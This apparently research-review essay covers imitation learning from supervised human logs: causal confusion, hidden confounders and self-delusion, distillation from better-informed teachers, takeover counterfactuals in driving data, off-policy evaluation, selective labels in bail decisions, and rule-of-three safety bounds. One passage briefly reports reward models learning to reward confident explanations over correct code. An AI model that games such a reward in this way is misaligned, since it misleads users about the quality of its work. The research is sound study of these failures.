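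An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would let the learner observe everything the expert used and keep adding demonstrations, including cases where the cue and the right action disagree, such as when the brake light is on but the road is empty. If the failure disappeared, the original demonstrations had covered too few cases. If it persisted with a capable network, the expert was probably using something the learner could not see. Spencer and colleagues agree that such a hidden cause would do harm even with unlimited data.

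Existing results don't settle the matter. Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning, given 25 demonstrations per task, came close to the expert on most of seven standard simulated tasks. They also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning weak, and report reasonable results with better optimization and different networks. The 100-hour policies in CARLA don't contradict these findings, because the extra hours came from the same town and did not provide the coverage that Spencer and colleagues' argument requires.

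The disagreement is partly about what to call the problem, since de Haan and colleagues also say that the damage appears when the situations change. Both accounts predict trouble for a model trained on a log of good driving, because a driver who brakes only for a reason never produces an example of a lit brake light on an empty road.

Spencer and colleagues suggest running the learner in a simulator to see which situations it gets into, then giving more weight to the expert's examples of those situations. This works only if the expert also encountered them at least occasionally. The researchers could not show a benefit on the standard tasks because plain cloning already did so well on them.

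### Recording what the human paid attention to

Another approach is to collect evidence of the human's reasons. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) tracked people's eyes while they played 15 Atari games and drove in the CARLA simulator. During training, it penalises the network when the parts of the image that most activate it differ from the parts the person looked at. The trained policy runs without eye-tracking data.

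Banayeeanzade and colleagues' gaze-based method raised scores by 27.1% on average over plain cloning in games that displayed the previous action on the screen, although two games showed almost no gain. When the action was not displayed, the average gain was 13.0%. In the CARLA driving simulator, the driving score improved by 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on others. Gaze can direct a network away from the digit that shows the previous action, but it doesn't prevent the network from inferring that action from a sequence of images. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method is not designed for this copycat problem.

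*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) has the teacher explain which objects matter for the task. Suppose a robot learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. "Go to the cup" and "go to the place beside the bowl" then fit the demonstrations equally well, and more demonstrations with the same arrangement won't show the robot which is right. The teacher therefore attaches small markers to the relevant objects and describes the task aloud. Software blanks out the rest of the image while the policy learns. A second network then learns to extract the same information from the full image, so the robot can later work without markers.

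In a simulated test of this, the robot had to pick up a red block. The demonstrations showed the block only on the left or right of the table. After 120 demonstrations, the robot trained with the new method almost always succeeded with the block in the middle, while the alternative methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. But the explanations may not account for the whole difference, because the new method also used extra scenes with randomly placed objects. These scenes gave the block's position but no demonstrated actions.

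In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) randomly vary the starting conditions of demonstrations. They hide a feature of the observations from the policy if no part of the starting state is statistically linked both to that feature and to the expert's subsequent actions. They prove that this never hides a real cause, under assumptions that include an expert who always reacts in the same way. Their method uses neither gaze nor explanations, but it requires control over how each demonstration begins.

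A developer can't add gaze data or random starting conditions to an existing log. Someone could mark the relevant objects afterwards, but would have to guess what the driver was thinking.

### When the system's own proposal misleads

In data from takeovers, the action the system proposed can be another misleading cue. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) worked with robots controlled by a large model while a human operator stood ready to take over. They left the large model unchanged and trained a small network to add an adjustment to its output. If the large model proposes $a_b$ and the operator does $a_h$, the small network's target is $a_h - a_b$.

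It seems natural to show the small network the proposal it has to adjust. But suppose the model proposes moving the gripper 10 millimetres to the right and the operator moves it 7. The target is $7 - 10 = -3$. The network can produce the $-10$ by copying its input and reversing the sign, which leaves it to learn the 7, the operator's entire movement. If $\hat{a}_h$ is its estimate of that movement, adding the adjustment to the proposal gives

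$$a_b + (\hat{a}_h - a_b) = \hat{a}_h$$

The proposal cancels out, so the small network has to learn the whole task from a few takeovers, and the large model's abilities go unused.

Guo and colleagues prove that if the network receives the proposal and can represent any function of its inputs, learning the adjustment is equivalent to ordinary behaviour cloning. Every solution to one problem corresponds to a solution to the other with the same training error, whatever the size of the dataset. Unlike speed in the inertia problem, which just happens to predict the expert's action, the proposal is part of the target. Copying it is therefore correct for that part, and more data can't reduce the copying. More takeovers could still improve the resulting policy, but it would remain a clone that makes no use of the large model.

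The solution is to withhold the proposal from the small network, except for the size of the proposed movement. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large model alone succeeded in 57.5% of attempts. Adding a small network that saw the proposal reduced this to 40.0%, while adding one that did not see it raised success to 95.0%. In many of the failures with the proposal included, the gripper hovered over the target and moved back and forth until time ran out. The number of trials was small. The solution probably depends on the network being small, since a powerful enough network could work out the proposal from the camera images.

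Guo and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot that had to push three kinds of plug into sockets. With two hours of human work, the method raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3% across 30 attempts. Adding data from the same amount of human work to the large model's training data and retraining it gave a success rate of only 20.0%.

### Signs of the human in a supervised log

A log of supervised use contains many traces of the supervisor, and some of them could mislead a policy as the dashboard light does. This is an inference from the experiments above, which did not test it.

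The takeover clips that Wang and Zhou collected include the driver's pedal and steering inputs. A policy that receives the pedal signal together with the camera image can predict braking almost perfectly from the pedal. But when nobody is in the driver's seat, the pedal never moves. A developer can easily remove that signal, but others are less obvious. For example, a driver may ease off the accelerator before braking, and the policy could learn to brake because the car is already slowing down.

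Suppose a coding assistant learns from logs that record which file the user has open. The fault will often be in that file, because the user has already gone looking for it. The assistant could learn to edit whichever file is open instead of searching for the fault, and it would have no such hint when working alone. It could also learn to look for faults only after a user complains, for example that a button still does nothing. This would not be causal confusion, because the complaint does cause the assistant to try again, but the assistant would still lack that cue when working alone.

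A developer could test for such dependence by training one policy with the traces and another without them, then comparing how well they do the task. If the second policy predicts the log less accurately but works better alone, relying on the traces made the first policy worse at the task.

A model can also learn the wrong cause from human judgements. A reward model is a network that learns to score behaviour from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that such a model can predict new preferences with very little error and still reward the wrong thing. A policy trained to maximize its score may then do the real task badly. For instance, if users tend to accept code that comes with a confident explanation, a reward model trained on their choices could learn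 to reward the explanation.

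## What goes wrong when the human knew something the record leaves out?

A driving policy can learn to brake in response to the brake light instead of the pedestrian, even though both are in the picture. In other cases, the cause of the human's action isn't in the data. For example, a programmer may reject a correct fix because a colleague has asked everyone to leave that file alone until Friday, but the log shows only the rejection. The request is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that influences both what the human does and how well it turns out.

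### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem in *Shaking the foundations* with an example involving two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The log records which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

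About half the entries show box 1 and the rest show box 2. All of them show a prize, and none shows a frog. A model trained on this log correctly learns that the expert opens each box about half the time and always finds a prize.

If the model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random, at the same frequencies as the expert. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because a prize followed every choice in its data, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, since the model uses its own action as evidence about the world.

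A bystander who sees an expert open box 1 can infer that the prize is there, because the expert knew where it was. Here it is right to condition on the action, which means updating on it like any other observed fact. But if the bystander tosses a coin and opens box 1 himself, he learns nothing about where the prize is until the box is open. His action is a causal intervention, written $do(a)$, and gives no information about the circumstances that would normally lead to it.

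Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box opened. Conditioning on $a=1$ gives

$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = \frac{P(a=1 \mid \theta=1)\,P(\theta=1)}{\sum_{\theta} P(a=1 \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)} = \frac{1 \times \frac12}{1 \times \frac12 + 0 \times \frac12} = 1$$

For a causal intervention, the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ drops out, because the coin doesn't depend on where the prize is. The probability of $\theta=1$ stays at one half, and the predicted chance of a prize is

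$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a=1)) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a=1)\,P(\theta) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

This calculation requires knowing that the prize was in place before the expert chose. If someone had put the prize in whichever box the player picked, certainty would be correct. The log would look the same in both cases, so the log alone can't determine which calculation the model should use.

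### How the error grows over several steps

When the model makes only one choice, self-delusion only makes it overconfident, because nobody without the expert's knowledge could do better than a coin toss. If more choices follow, self-delusion also affects those.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a row of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best but is slightly careless, playing it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model imitates this expert for twenty rounds. Its input includes its own earlier choices and their results, but not which machine is best.

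Suppose the model picks machine 3 at random for its first play and wins nothing. A loss is a third as likely on the best machine as on any other, so this should count against machine 3. If the model treats its choice as a causal intervention, it updates only on the loss, and its probability that machine 3 is the best falls from 20% to about 8%. If it treats the choice as the expert's, it also takes the choice as evidence for machine 3, because the expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best. Multiplying six by one third doubles the odds of machine 3 against each alternative, and the probability rises to 33%.

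A model that makes this mistake therefore becomes more likely to play machine 3 after losing on it. In one simulated run, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although machine 1 was the best. The model settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs with the mistake. In three runs with the correct calculation, it played machine 1 in at least eight of the last ten rounds.

This resembles the copycat problem, in which a policy repeats its last action. But better coverage of the same situations would not fix it, because the expert's past choices in the log are informative and the model's own choices are not.

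### Training with the expert present

As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose training the model with an expert who knows the hidden factor. At each step the model predicts what the expert would do and acts on that prediction. The expert then reveals the choice they would have made, and the less probability the model gave that choice, the larger its penalty. The task continues from the model's action, not the expert's. This is called counterfactual teaching because the penalty depends on an action that nobody carried out.

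The model also learns to predict what happens after its own action, using the actual result as the training signal. Ortega and colleagues call this factual teaching. In the box game, the model would open boxes at random, find a frog half the time, and learn to predict a prize with probability one half.

Counterfactual teaching is similar to DAgger, which also needs a teacher during training. A fixed log of demonstrations can't replace the teacher. If the model plays machine 3 where the recorded expert played machine 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with machine 3 may not help, because it may come from a game in which machine 3 was the best. Even a log containing every possible sequence would have this problem. According to Ortega and colleagues, the developer has to add assumptions about what the hidden factor might be. In 2021, they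 considered how to build these assumptions into training an open problem. A log of corrections comes somewhat closer to counterfactual teaching, because it shows an informed person responding to the system's own action.

### What a coding log leaves out

A user's deadline is a likely hidden confounder in a coding assistant's logs. Suppose some users had a release that afternoon and chose quick patches, while others had more time and chose thorough repairs with tests. None of them mentioned how much time they had. An assistant that imitates these choices might start with a quick patch by chance. If it then treats its own patch as a sign that time is short, it will skip the tests as well.

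This example is an analogy with the slot machines. Ortega and colleagues argue that language models are prone to self-delusion because a model predicts its next words from text that includes the words it has already generated. They did not test this on a language model. They support it with theory and an imagined conversation in which a fast-food chatbot keeps returning to cheeseburgers after the customer has said that the menu is tacos.

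The harm also depends on what kind of knowledge is missing. An assistant might infer an unwritten convention from the existing code because it applies throughout the project, but a colleague's spoken request may apply only once and leave no trace. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) cites a study that found a similar pattern when a language model learned from a copy of itself that had extra information. The method worked when that information was a rule shared across many inputs and failed when it was specific to one input, such as the answer to a single problem.

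### Experiments with better-informed teachers

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, tested what happens when a language model imitates correct work by an author who already knew the answer. They had a model solve mathematics problems, either unaided or after being shown a correct solution. They then trained copies of the model on 800 correct answers, either all unaided or all written with the solution available.

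The original model scored 54.8% on AIME24, a set of competition math problems. It scored 51.0% after training on the unaided answers and 20.2% after training on the answers written with a solution in view. In a related comparison, unaided answers contained about 180 words such as "wait" or "maybe", while answers written with the full solution in view contained about 9. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model lost the habit of expressing doubt, which helps it notice and fix errors. The informed answers were also only about a sixth as long, so this comparison doesn't show whether the harm came from the missing doubt or from the missing work.

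The damage can be worse when the model has to act. Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, trained small language models to operate simulated apps by writing code. At each step, the model learned to match how a copy of itself, given extra instructions for the task, would have continued. On the standard test tasks, without those instructions, one model's success rate fell from 15.5% to 7.7% after training, and another's fell from 14.6% to 0.7%.

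In one task, the model had to find the artist who appeared most often in a user's music recommendations. With the instructions, it fetched the recommendations, counted the artists and submitted the answer. The trained model without instructions also finished in two steps, but it fetched playlists, declared the task complete before computing anything, and submitted a variable it had never filled in.

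Self-delusion is probably not the main explanation, because the informed copy judged the model's own actions, much as the expert does in counterfactual teaching. But the model can't match a teacher whose choices depend on information the model doesn't have. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that, under a common training loss, the model can at best match the teacher's average behavior across all the possible hidden information. In the box game, this average is a coin toss. It would still be one if the player could look under the lids first, because an expert who knows where the prize is never needs to look.

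When the record omits a fact the expert knew, the model may treat its own guesses as evidence, and it may also never learn to look for that fact. Counterfactual teaching is enough for the slot machines because every play provides some information, but an agent that doesn't know how an app works needs to learn to look it up. Neither experiment used logs from human users, but a programmer who already knows where a fault is will also skip the search.

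### When the missing fact can be recovered

If the model's observations reveal the hidden factor, conditioning and causal intervention give the same prediction, and self-delusion disappears. Robert and Qader (2026) draw a similar rule from robotics in *One Symptom, Three Levers*. A teacher's extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives, and harmful if the student has to assume it. For example, a simulated car with only a camera can learn from an expert program that knows the exact position of everything on the road, as long as the camera shows what the expert reacts to.

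When the human knew something the record leaves out, the data often doesn't prepare a system to act alone. In the CARLA driving simulator, expert programs brake for road users that the sensors of the student, the system trained to imitate them, can't detect. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) limited the expert to what the student could perceive and made it more cautious where the student would be uncertain. The expert drove no better than before, but with the same network and amount of data, the student's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on routes of about two kilometres. On a test with much shorter routes, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9.

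Once a drive is over, nobody can limit what the human driver saw. But a developer can sometimes give the system more of the information the human had, for instance by letting a coding assistant read the team's messages and release calendar.

A policy may also be able to infer the hidden factor as it acts. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied tasks in which the factor stays fixed throughout. They proved that a learner can eventually match the expert's average performance if its history reveals the factor and early mistakes are recoverable. The guarantee covers methods that train the learner on the results of its own actions, but not behaviour cloning.

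In their 2,000-round version of the slot-machine task, cloning sometimes matched the expert and sometimes did no better than chance. A small change in how reliable the expert or the feedback was could switch it from one result to the other. Cloning worked under a wider range of conditions when the expert made more mistakes. This fits the earlier arithmetic, because a careless expert's choices are weaker evidence, so the model is less misled when it treats its own choices as the expert's.

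Swamy and colleagues also trained a simulated runner to copy an expert that had access to the target speed. The learner received only a signal of whether it was currently too fast or too slow. A cloned policy performed worse on average when it was also given the last five steps, although this history should have helped it infer the target. The same history did not cause a sharp decline with DAgger. The 2025 paper *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* extends the theory to hidden factors that change during a task.

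### Learning how to find out

Another option is to collect demonstrations from people who also lack the information. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, had people watch through a robot arm's cameras and steer it to push pegs into matching holes. In some sessions, software masked the shape of the hole, so people had to try different positions until the peg went in. The log kept the unmasked images, so the recorded data differed only in how people behaved.

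After training on two shapes, a robot that copied people who had a full view succeeded in 20% and 17% of attempts on two new shapes, while a robot that copied people who had a masked view succeeded in 100% and 96%. But hiding too much made results worse. When Zisselman and colleagues covered the images in heavy random noise instead, people succeeded only 58% of the time, and the robot did worse on the training shapes than with no noise.

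Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, showed that a recording can even teach a general way of experimenting. Their simulated expert faced five variables, some of which influenced others through connections that changed each episode. The expert set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one particular variable as large as possible. A network learned to copy these recordings by behaviour cloning.

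The researchers left every case in which variable D influenced variable E out of the training data, then tested the network on cases where D was the main influence on E. The network carried out the experiments, found the connection and scored near the best possible. It needed to be able to act during the test, because observing the variables was not enough.

Lampinen and colleagues did a similar test with Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. The model had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined a reward. After four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features, it could also discover when the answer was the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

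These results are consistent with the box game because the expert in these recordings starts out not knowing the hidden connections. Its first actions are the same whatever the connections are, so a model that repeats them gains no false evidence about the connections. The expert's later actions do depend on the connections, but by then its experiments have revealed them and the results are in the record. Lampinen and colleagues used simple systems and practically unlimited data, and they expect training on a model's own actions to produce more robust strategies.

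By the same reasoning, a coding assistant might learn more about working alone from the logs of programmers who are new to a project than from the logs of those who know it well. Newcomers have to search the files, run the code and ask about conventions, and their logs show how they did it. This is untested, and it would work only if the assistant can do those things too.

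## What can supervised records not tell us about unsupervised performance?

Before letting a system work alone, a developer needs to know how often it will fail, whatever data it learned from. Supervised logs can cover thousands of hours of the system at work, but whenever a person steps in to prevent an accident, the developer doesn't learn whether it would have happened otherwise.

### What the car would have done

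A log can't show what the system would have done if the human hadn't taken over, but it can provide bounds on how often the system would have crashed.

Suppose a car makes 10,000 trips under supervision. The driver takes over on 200 of them, and on the other 9,800 the car drives itself throughout and crashes twice. Let $q$ be the share of the 200 takeover trips on which the car would have crashed if left alone. Its crash rate without a driver would then have been

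$$\frac{9{,}800}{10{,}000} \times \frac{2}{9{,}800} + \frac{200}{10{,}000} \times q = 0.0002 + 0.02\,q$$

The log doesn't contain $q$, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the system might have crashed on anywhere from 2 to 202 trips on its own. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), a post on an econometrics blog, traces this kind of worst-case bound to a 1990 paper by the economist Manski.

More data of the same kind doesn't narrow the range. With a million trips and the same rates, the range would be 200 to 20,200 crashes, which is unchanged as a percentage of trips. The width of that percentage range depends only on how often people take over.

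The calculation assumes that the log contains every crash and every takeover, that a trip counts as at most one crash, and that the trips the car later makes alone resemble the recorded ones. It also assumes that the 9,800 trips without a takeover would have gone the same way with nobody in the driver's seat. If drivers helped in ways not logged as takeovers, for example by pressing the accelerator when the car hesitated at a junction, the car alone could have crashed on more than 202 trips.

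Evidence about individual takeovers narrows the range. If engineers establish that on 150 of the 200 trips the driver only wanted a different route and the car would have continued safely, the upper limit falls to 52. If tests on a closed track show that the car would certainly have hit something on five of the others, the lower limit rises to 7. A general assumption may narrow the range much less. For example, it seems safe to assume that takeover trips were at least as dangerous as the rest, but this raises the lower limit only from 2 to about 2.04.

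### Simulating the missing seconds

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix by cars from Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project. Nearly all of those miles were driven with a trained operator ready to take over. For each takeover, Daniel Schwall and colleagues gave the car's software the car's position, speed and sensor records, and simulated what the car would have done over the next few seconds. They then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of anyone else on the road.

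An overlap in the simulation doesn't always mean there would have been a crash, because other people would have reacted to what the car did. Suppose the car begins to slow for a pedestrian. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, so he takes over and maintains speed, and the driver behind has no reason to brake. If a simulation slows the car but replays the recorded movement of the driver behind, it produces a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided. In such cases, Schwall and colleagues replaced the recorded movement with a model of how people brake and swerve.

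The cars had 20 actual contacts with other road users or objects, including very minor ones. In simulation, there were 27 more, which the operators had apparently prevented. Of the eight contacts serious enough to set off an airbag, five occurred only in simulation, so the actual record alone would have made the system look considerably safer than it was.

More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, so there were over 27,000 takeovers. Without simulation, worst-case bounds on the number of contacts would therefore have run from about 20 to more than 27,000. Simulation replaced that range with a single estimate of 47.

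That estimate can only be as accurate as the simulation's model of how other people behave. Schwall and colleagues used one fixed response for each situation, but a real driver might have been distracted at the critical moment. They describe the simulations as informative but not definitive. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company considers neither simulation nor actual driving sufficient by itself to decide that a system is ready.

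Newer simulators face the same difficulty. *ReactDrive* (2026) presents a model that generates scenes of traffic reacting to a car's movements. Recordings contain no reactions to movements the car didn't make, so the researchers asked people which of two generated scenes had the more plausible reactions. People preferred the new model's scenes in 96.0% of 623 comparisons with older models. This is good evidence that the reactions look plausible, but not that real drivers would have reacted that way.

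### Judging a new policy from old logs

A developer may also want to use an old log to predict how well a new policy would do. If the old policy sometimes chose the actions that the new one favours, the developer can count those entries more heavily. This is importance weighting. Let $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the old policy chose action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ the probability under the new policy. For tasks with a single decision, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the standard estimate of the new policy's average reward from $n$ entries:

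$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i$$

Suppose a coding assistant faces a failing test 100 times. Each time, it can patch the faulty line or rewrite the whole function, and the reward is 1 if the test then passes and 0 if it doesn't. The old assistant usually patches, and the new one would usually rewrite.

| | Patch | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
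| Entries in the log | 80 | 20 |
| Successes | 40 | 15 |
| Probability under the old policy | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability under the new policy | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weight | 0.25 | 4 |
| Weighted successes | 10 | 60 |

The old assistant succeeded in 55 of 100 cases. The estimate for the new assistant is $(10 + 60)/100$, or 70%, although nobody has run it.

Now suppose that the new assistant would patch with probability 0.2, rewrite with probability 0.3, and otherwise replace the software library that the function depends on. The weight for a rewrite is now 1.5, and the estimate is $(10 + 22.5)/100$, or 32.5%. The old assistant never replaced the library, so the log has no entries for half of the new assistant's behaviour, and that half adds nothing to the sum. The estimate is therefore the same as if replacing the library always failed.

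If the developer instead scores a success as 0 and a failure as −1, the same log gives an estimate of −0.175, which corresponds to a success rate of 82.5%. This calculation treats replacing the library as always successful. The true success rate could be anywhere between the earlier estimate and 82.5%.

Importance weighting needs overlap, which means the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that without overlap, the estimate is wrong by exactly the amount the missing actions contribute to the new policy's average reward. In one of their examples, rewards run from −1 to 0, and a bad policy with an average reward of −0.7 makes 60% of its choices among actions that never appear in the log. If each of those actions earns −1, the estimate omits −0.6 and comes out at −0.1 instead of −0.7. Training that selects the policy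 with the highest estimate may then pick the bad one, even with unlimited data.

The error may also be hard to notice. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes an extreme case where the log contains only actions that the new policy would never take. The estimate is then zero for every sample, so it looks perfectly precise.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to deal with actions missing from the records. The first is to forbid them, but then the new policy can never choose the best action if the old one didn't. The second is to predict their rewards from similar cases, which works only as well as the predictions. The third, which was particularly effective in their experiments, is to consider only policies that rarely choose missing actions. For a system meant to take over the human's part of the work, this restriction could rule out much of what it has to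 do.

Long tasks add another difficulty because the weights for successive decisions multiply. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to make each of 20 recorded choices, that recording gets a weight of about 3,300. A handful of such recordings can then determine the whole estimate.

The records of the 200 takeover trips don't show what would have happened if the driver had let the car carry on. Weighting the recorded trips can't fill that gap if every driver would have taken over in those situations. If some drivers would have waited, their trips provide some basis for comparison, but the developer would still have to estimate how likely a takeover was in each situation, and the record may not include what the driver saw.

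### The bail problem

Courts have a similar problem with bail. *The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), considers judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The court learns whether a defendant would return for his hearing only if the judge releases him. The known outcomes, or labels, are selective because a human decision determines which cases have them. Similarly, when a human driver takes over from a self-driving car, the car's log doesn't show what would have happened without the takeover.

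In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City to find out whether a program that predicts risk could make better bail decisions than judges. They point out that the effect of jailing someone a judge released is easy to work out, because the record shows what that person did, but the effect of releasing someone a judge jailed is much harder to know. By the same reasoning, the log of a supervised self-driving car can show fairly well what more supervision would have prevented, but it gives little information about what would happen with less.

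One solution, which Lakkaraju and colleagues call contraction, uses differences between judges. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The program starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and selects the ten with the highest predicted risk for jail. The researchers can then compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the strict judge's 80.

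Kleinberg and colleagues found that stricter judges jailed an extra 13.0% of defendants compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, and crime fell by 18.7%. For New York, "crime" here means failing to appear in court. Choosing which defendants to jail by predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction by jailing only an extra 6.3%.

A company that employs test drivers could do something similar by randomly assigning cautious drivers and patient drivers to trips. Ordinary car owners choose their own cars and routes, so comparing them would provide much weaker evidence.

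Contraction can't estimate outcomes for people whom even the most lenient judge jails. Kleinberg and colleagues filled in those outcomes from released defendants with similar records, and they estimate that the program could jail about 42% fewer people without increasing crime. This assumes that the judges didn't know something important that the records leave out, although the researchers report similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about such knowledge. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) takes a stricter approach and gives only a range when the judge may have seen more than the record contains. A single figure requires overlap and an assumption that the missing outcomes don't differ systematically from known outcomes in similar cases.

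Another approach relies on agreement between experts. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that some defendants have practically no chance of release, so overlap fails for them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains the proposed remedy, which is to assume a bad outcome wherever the experts consistently refuse release. For a car, this would mean counting a failure wherever nearly every driver takes over. This assumption is cautious, but it would be wrong if drivers were all reacting to something harmless, such as the car passing lorries a little closer than they like.

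Kleinberg and colleagues also found that unrecorded factors can make decisions worse. They trained a second program to predict what a judge would decide from the recorded facts, then simulated releasing defendants in the order it gave. This worked much better than the judges' real decisions, so the unrecorded factors that influenced the judges, such as their mood or a defendant's appearance, had on balance made their decisions worse. Some takeovers may also result from irrelevant influences like these.

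### How supervision changes the record

The log is missing some outcomes, and the ones it does contain can also mislead, because they depend on when people act, how they behave around the system and what they use it for.

Most takeovers come early, meaning that nothing would have happened without them. In the Waymo data, more than 99.9% of takeovers prevented no contact in simulation. Counting every takeover as a failure would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger. Early takeovers also keep the most informative moments out of the log. If a driver always brakes two seconds before the system would have, the log never shows whether the system would have braked in time.

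When an operator takes over too late to prevent a crash, a log that assigns each crash to whoever was in control at the time would count it against the operator. This would apply to two of the actual contacts that Schwall and colleagues report, even though the simulations suggest that both would have been somewhat worse without the takeover.

A system's recommendations can also change the decisions of the people supervising it. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. When the recommendation was lenient, judges made 50% more lenient decisions in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant went on to commit a violent crime. If the same happens with a coding assistant, users will accept some changes because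 the assistant proposed them, so their approval won't be a fully independent check on its work.

Users can also adapt to an assistant's weaknesses. A programmer who has learned that an assistant mishandles dates may spell out the date format in every request. The assistant then appears to handle dates well in the log. If it later works from brief requests by people who don't know about this weakness, it will probably do worse.

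Finally, supervised records depend on which tasks people choose to hand over. Suppose a self-driving car fails on 1 in 1,000 motorway trips and 20 in 1,000 city trips, and its owners use the system on the motorway 90% of the time. The log will show 2.9 failures per 1,000 trips. If the car later drives alone and half its trips are in the city, the rate will be 10.5 per 1,000, although the system hasn't changed. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post whose author also wrote the book *How Safe Is Safe Enough*, similarly warns that it is misleading to compare a system's record in low-risk conditions with an average that includes high-risk ones.

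If the log includes enough trips of each kind, a developer can correct for owners' choices about when to use the system by weighting the trips in the proportions expected in unsupervised use. But if owners always switch the system off in snow, weighting can't help, because the log has no record of the system driving in snow.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose a system has worked alone for $n$ trials without a single failure. If each trial has the same probability $p$ of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

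$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons who report a complication rate of zero in a series of more than 30 patients. By this rule, after 300 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%.

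*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using the limit as a best guess, out of caution, can lead to bad decisions later. It is better to combine the clean record with everything else known about the risk. For instance, a hospital that treated a new operation as if it killed 1% of patients might keep using an older one that is actually more dangerous.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) apply the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

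A real fleet will have some failures, and measuring their rate takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive until it had been involved in about 96 deaths to estimate its death rate to within 20%. The table gives the miles needed for this and for two other goals, using American rates for deaths, injuries and crashes.

| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
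|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't show by test-driving alone that a self-driving car is safe before they release it, at least in terms of deaths and injuries. They treat the death rate for human drivers as fixed and known, which makes the task look easier than it is. The cars also change during testing, so miles driven before a major software update may no longer count.

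Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, reaches a more optimistic result with a different criterion, a "Vision Zero" target for fatal crashes. Fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China would need to drive only millions of miles to show that they meet it. In Sweden the figure is 1.9 billion, because fatal crashes are already rare there and a safer human record is harder to match demonstrably. Waymo's experience is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about severe crashes. Schwall and colleagues say that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions, but not to draw conclusions about the most serious ones.

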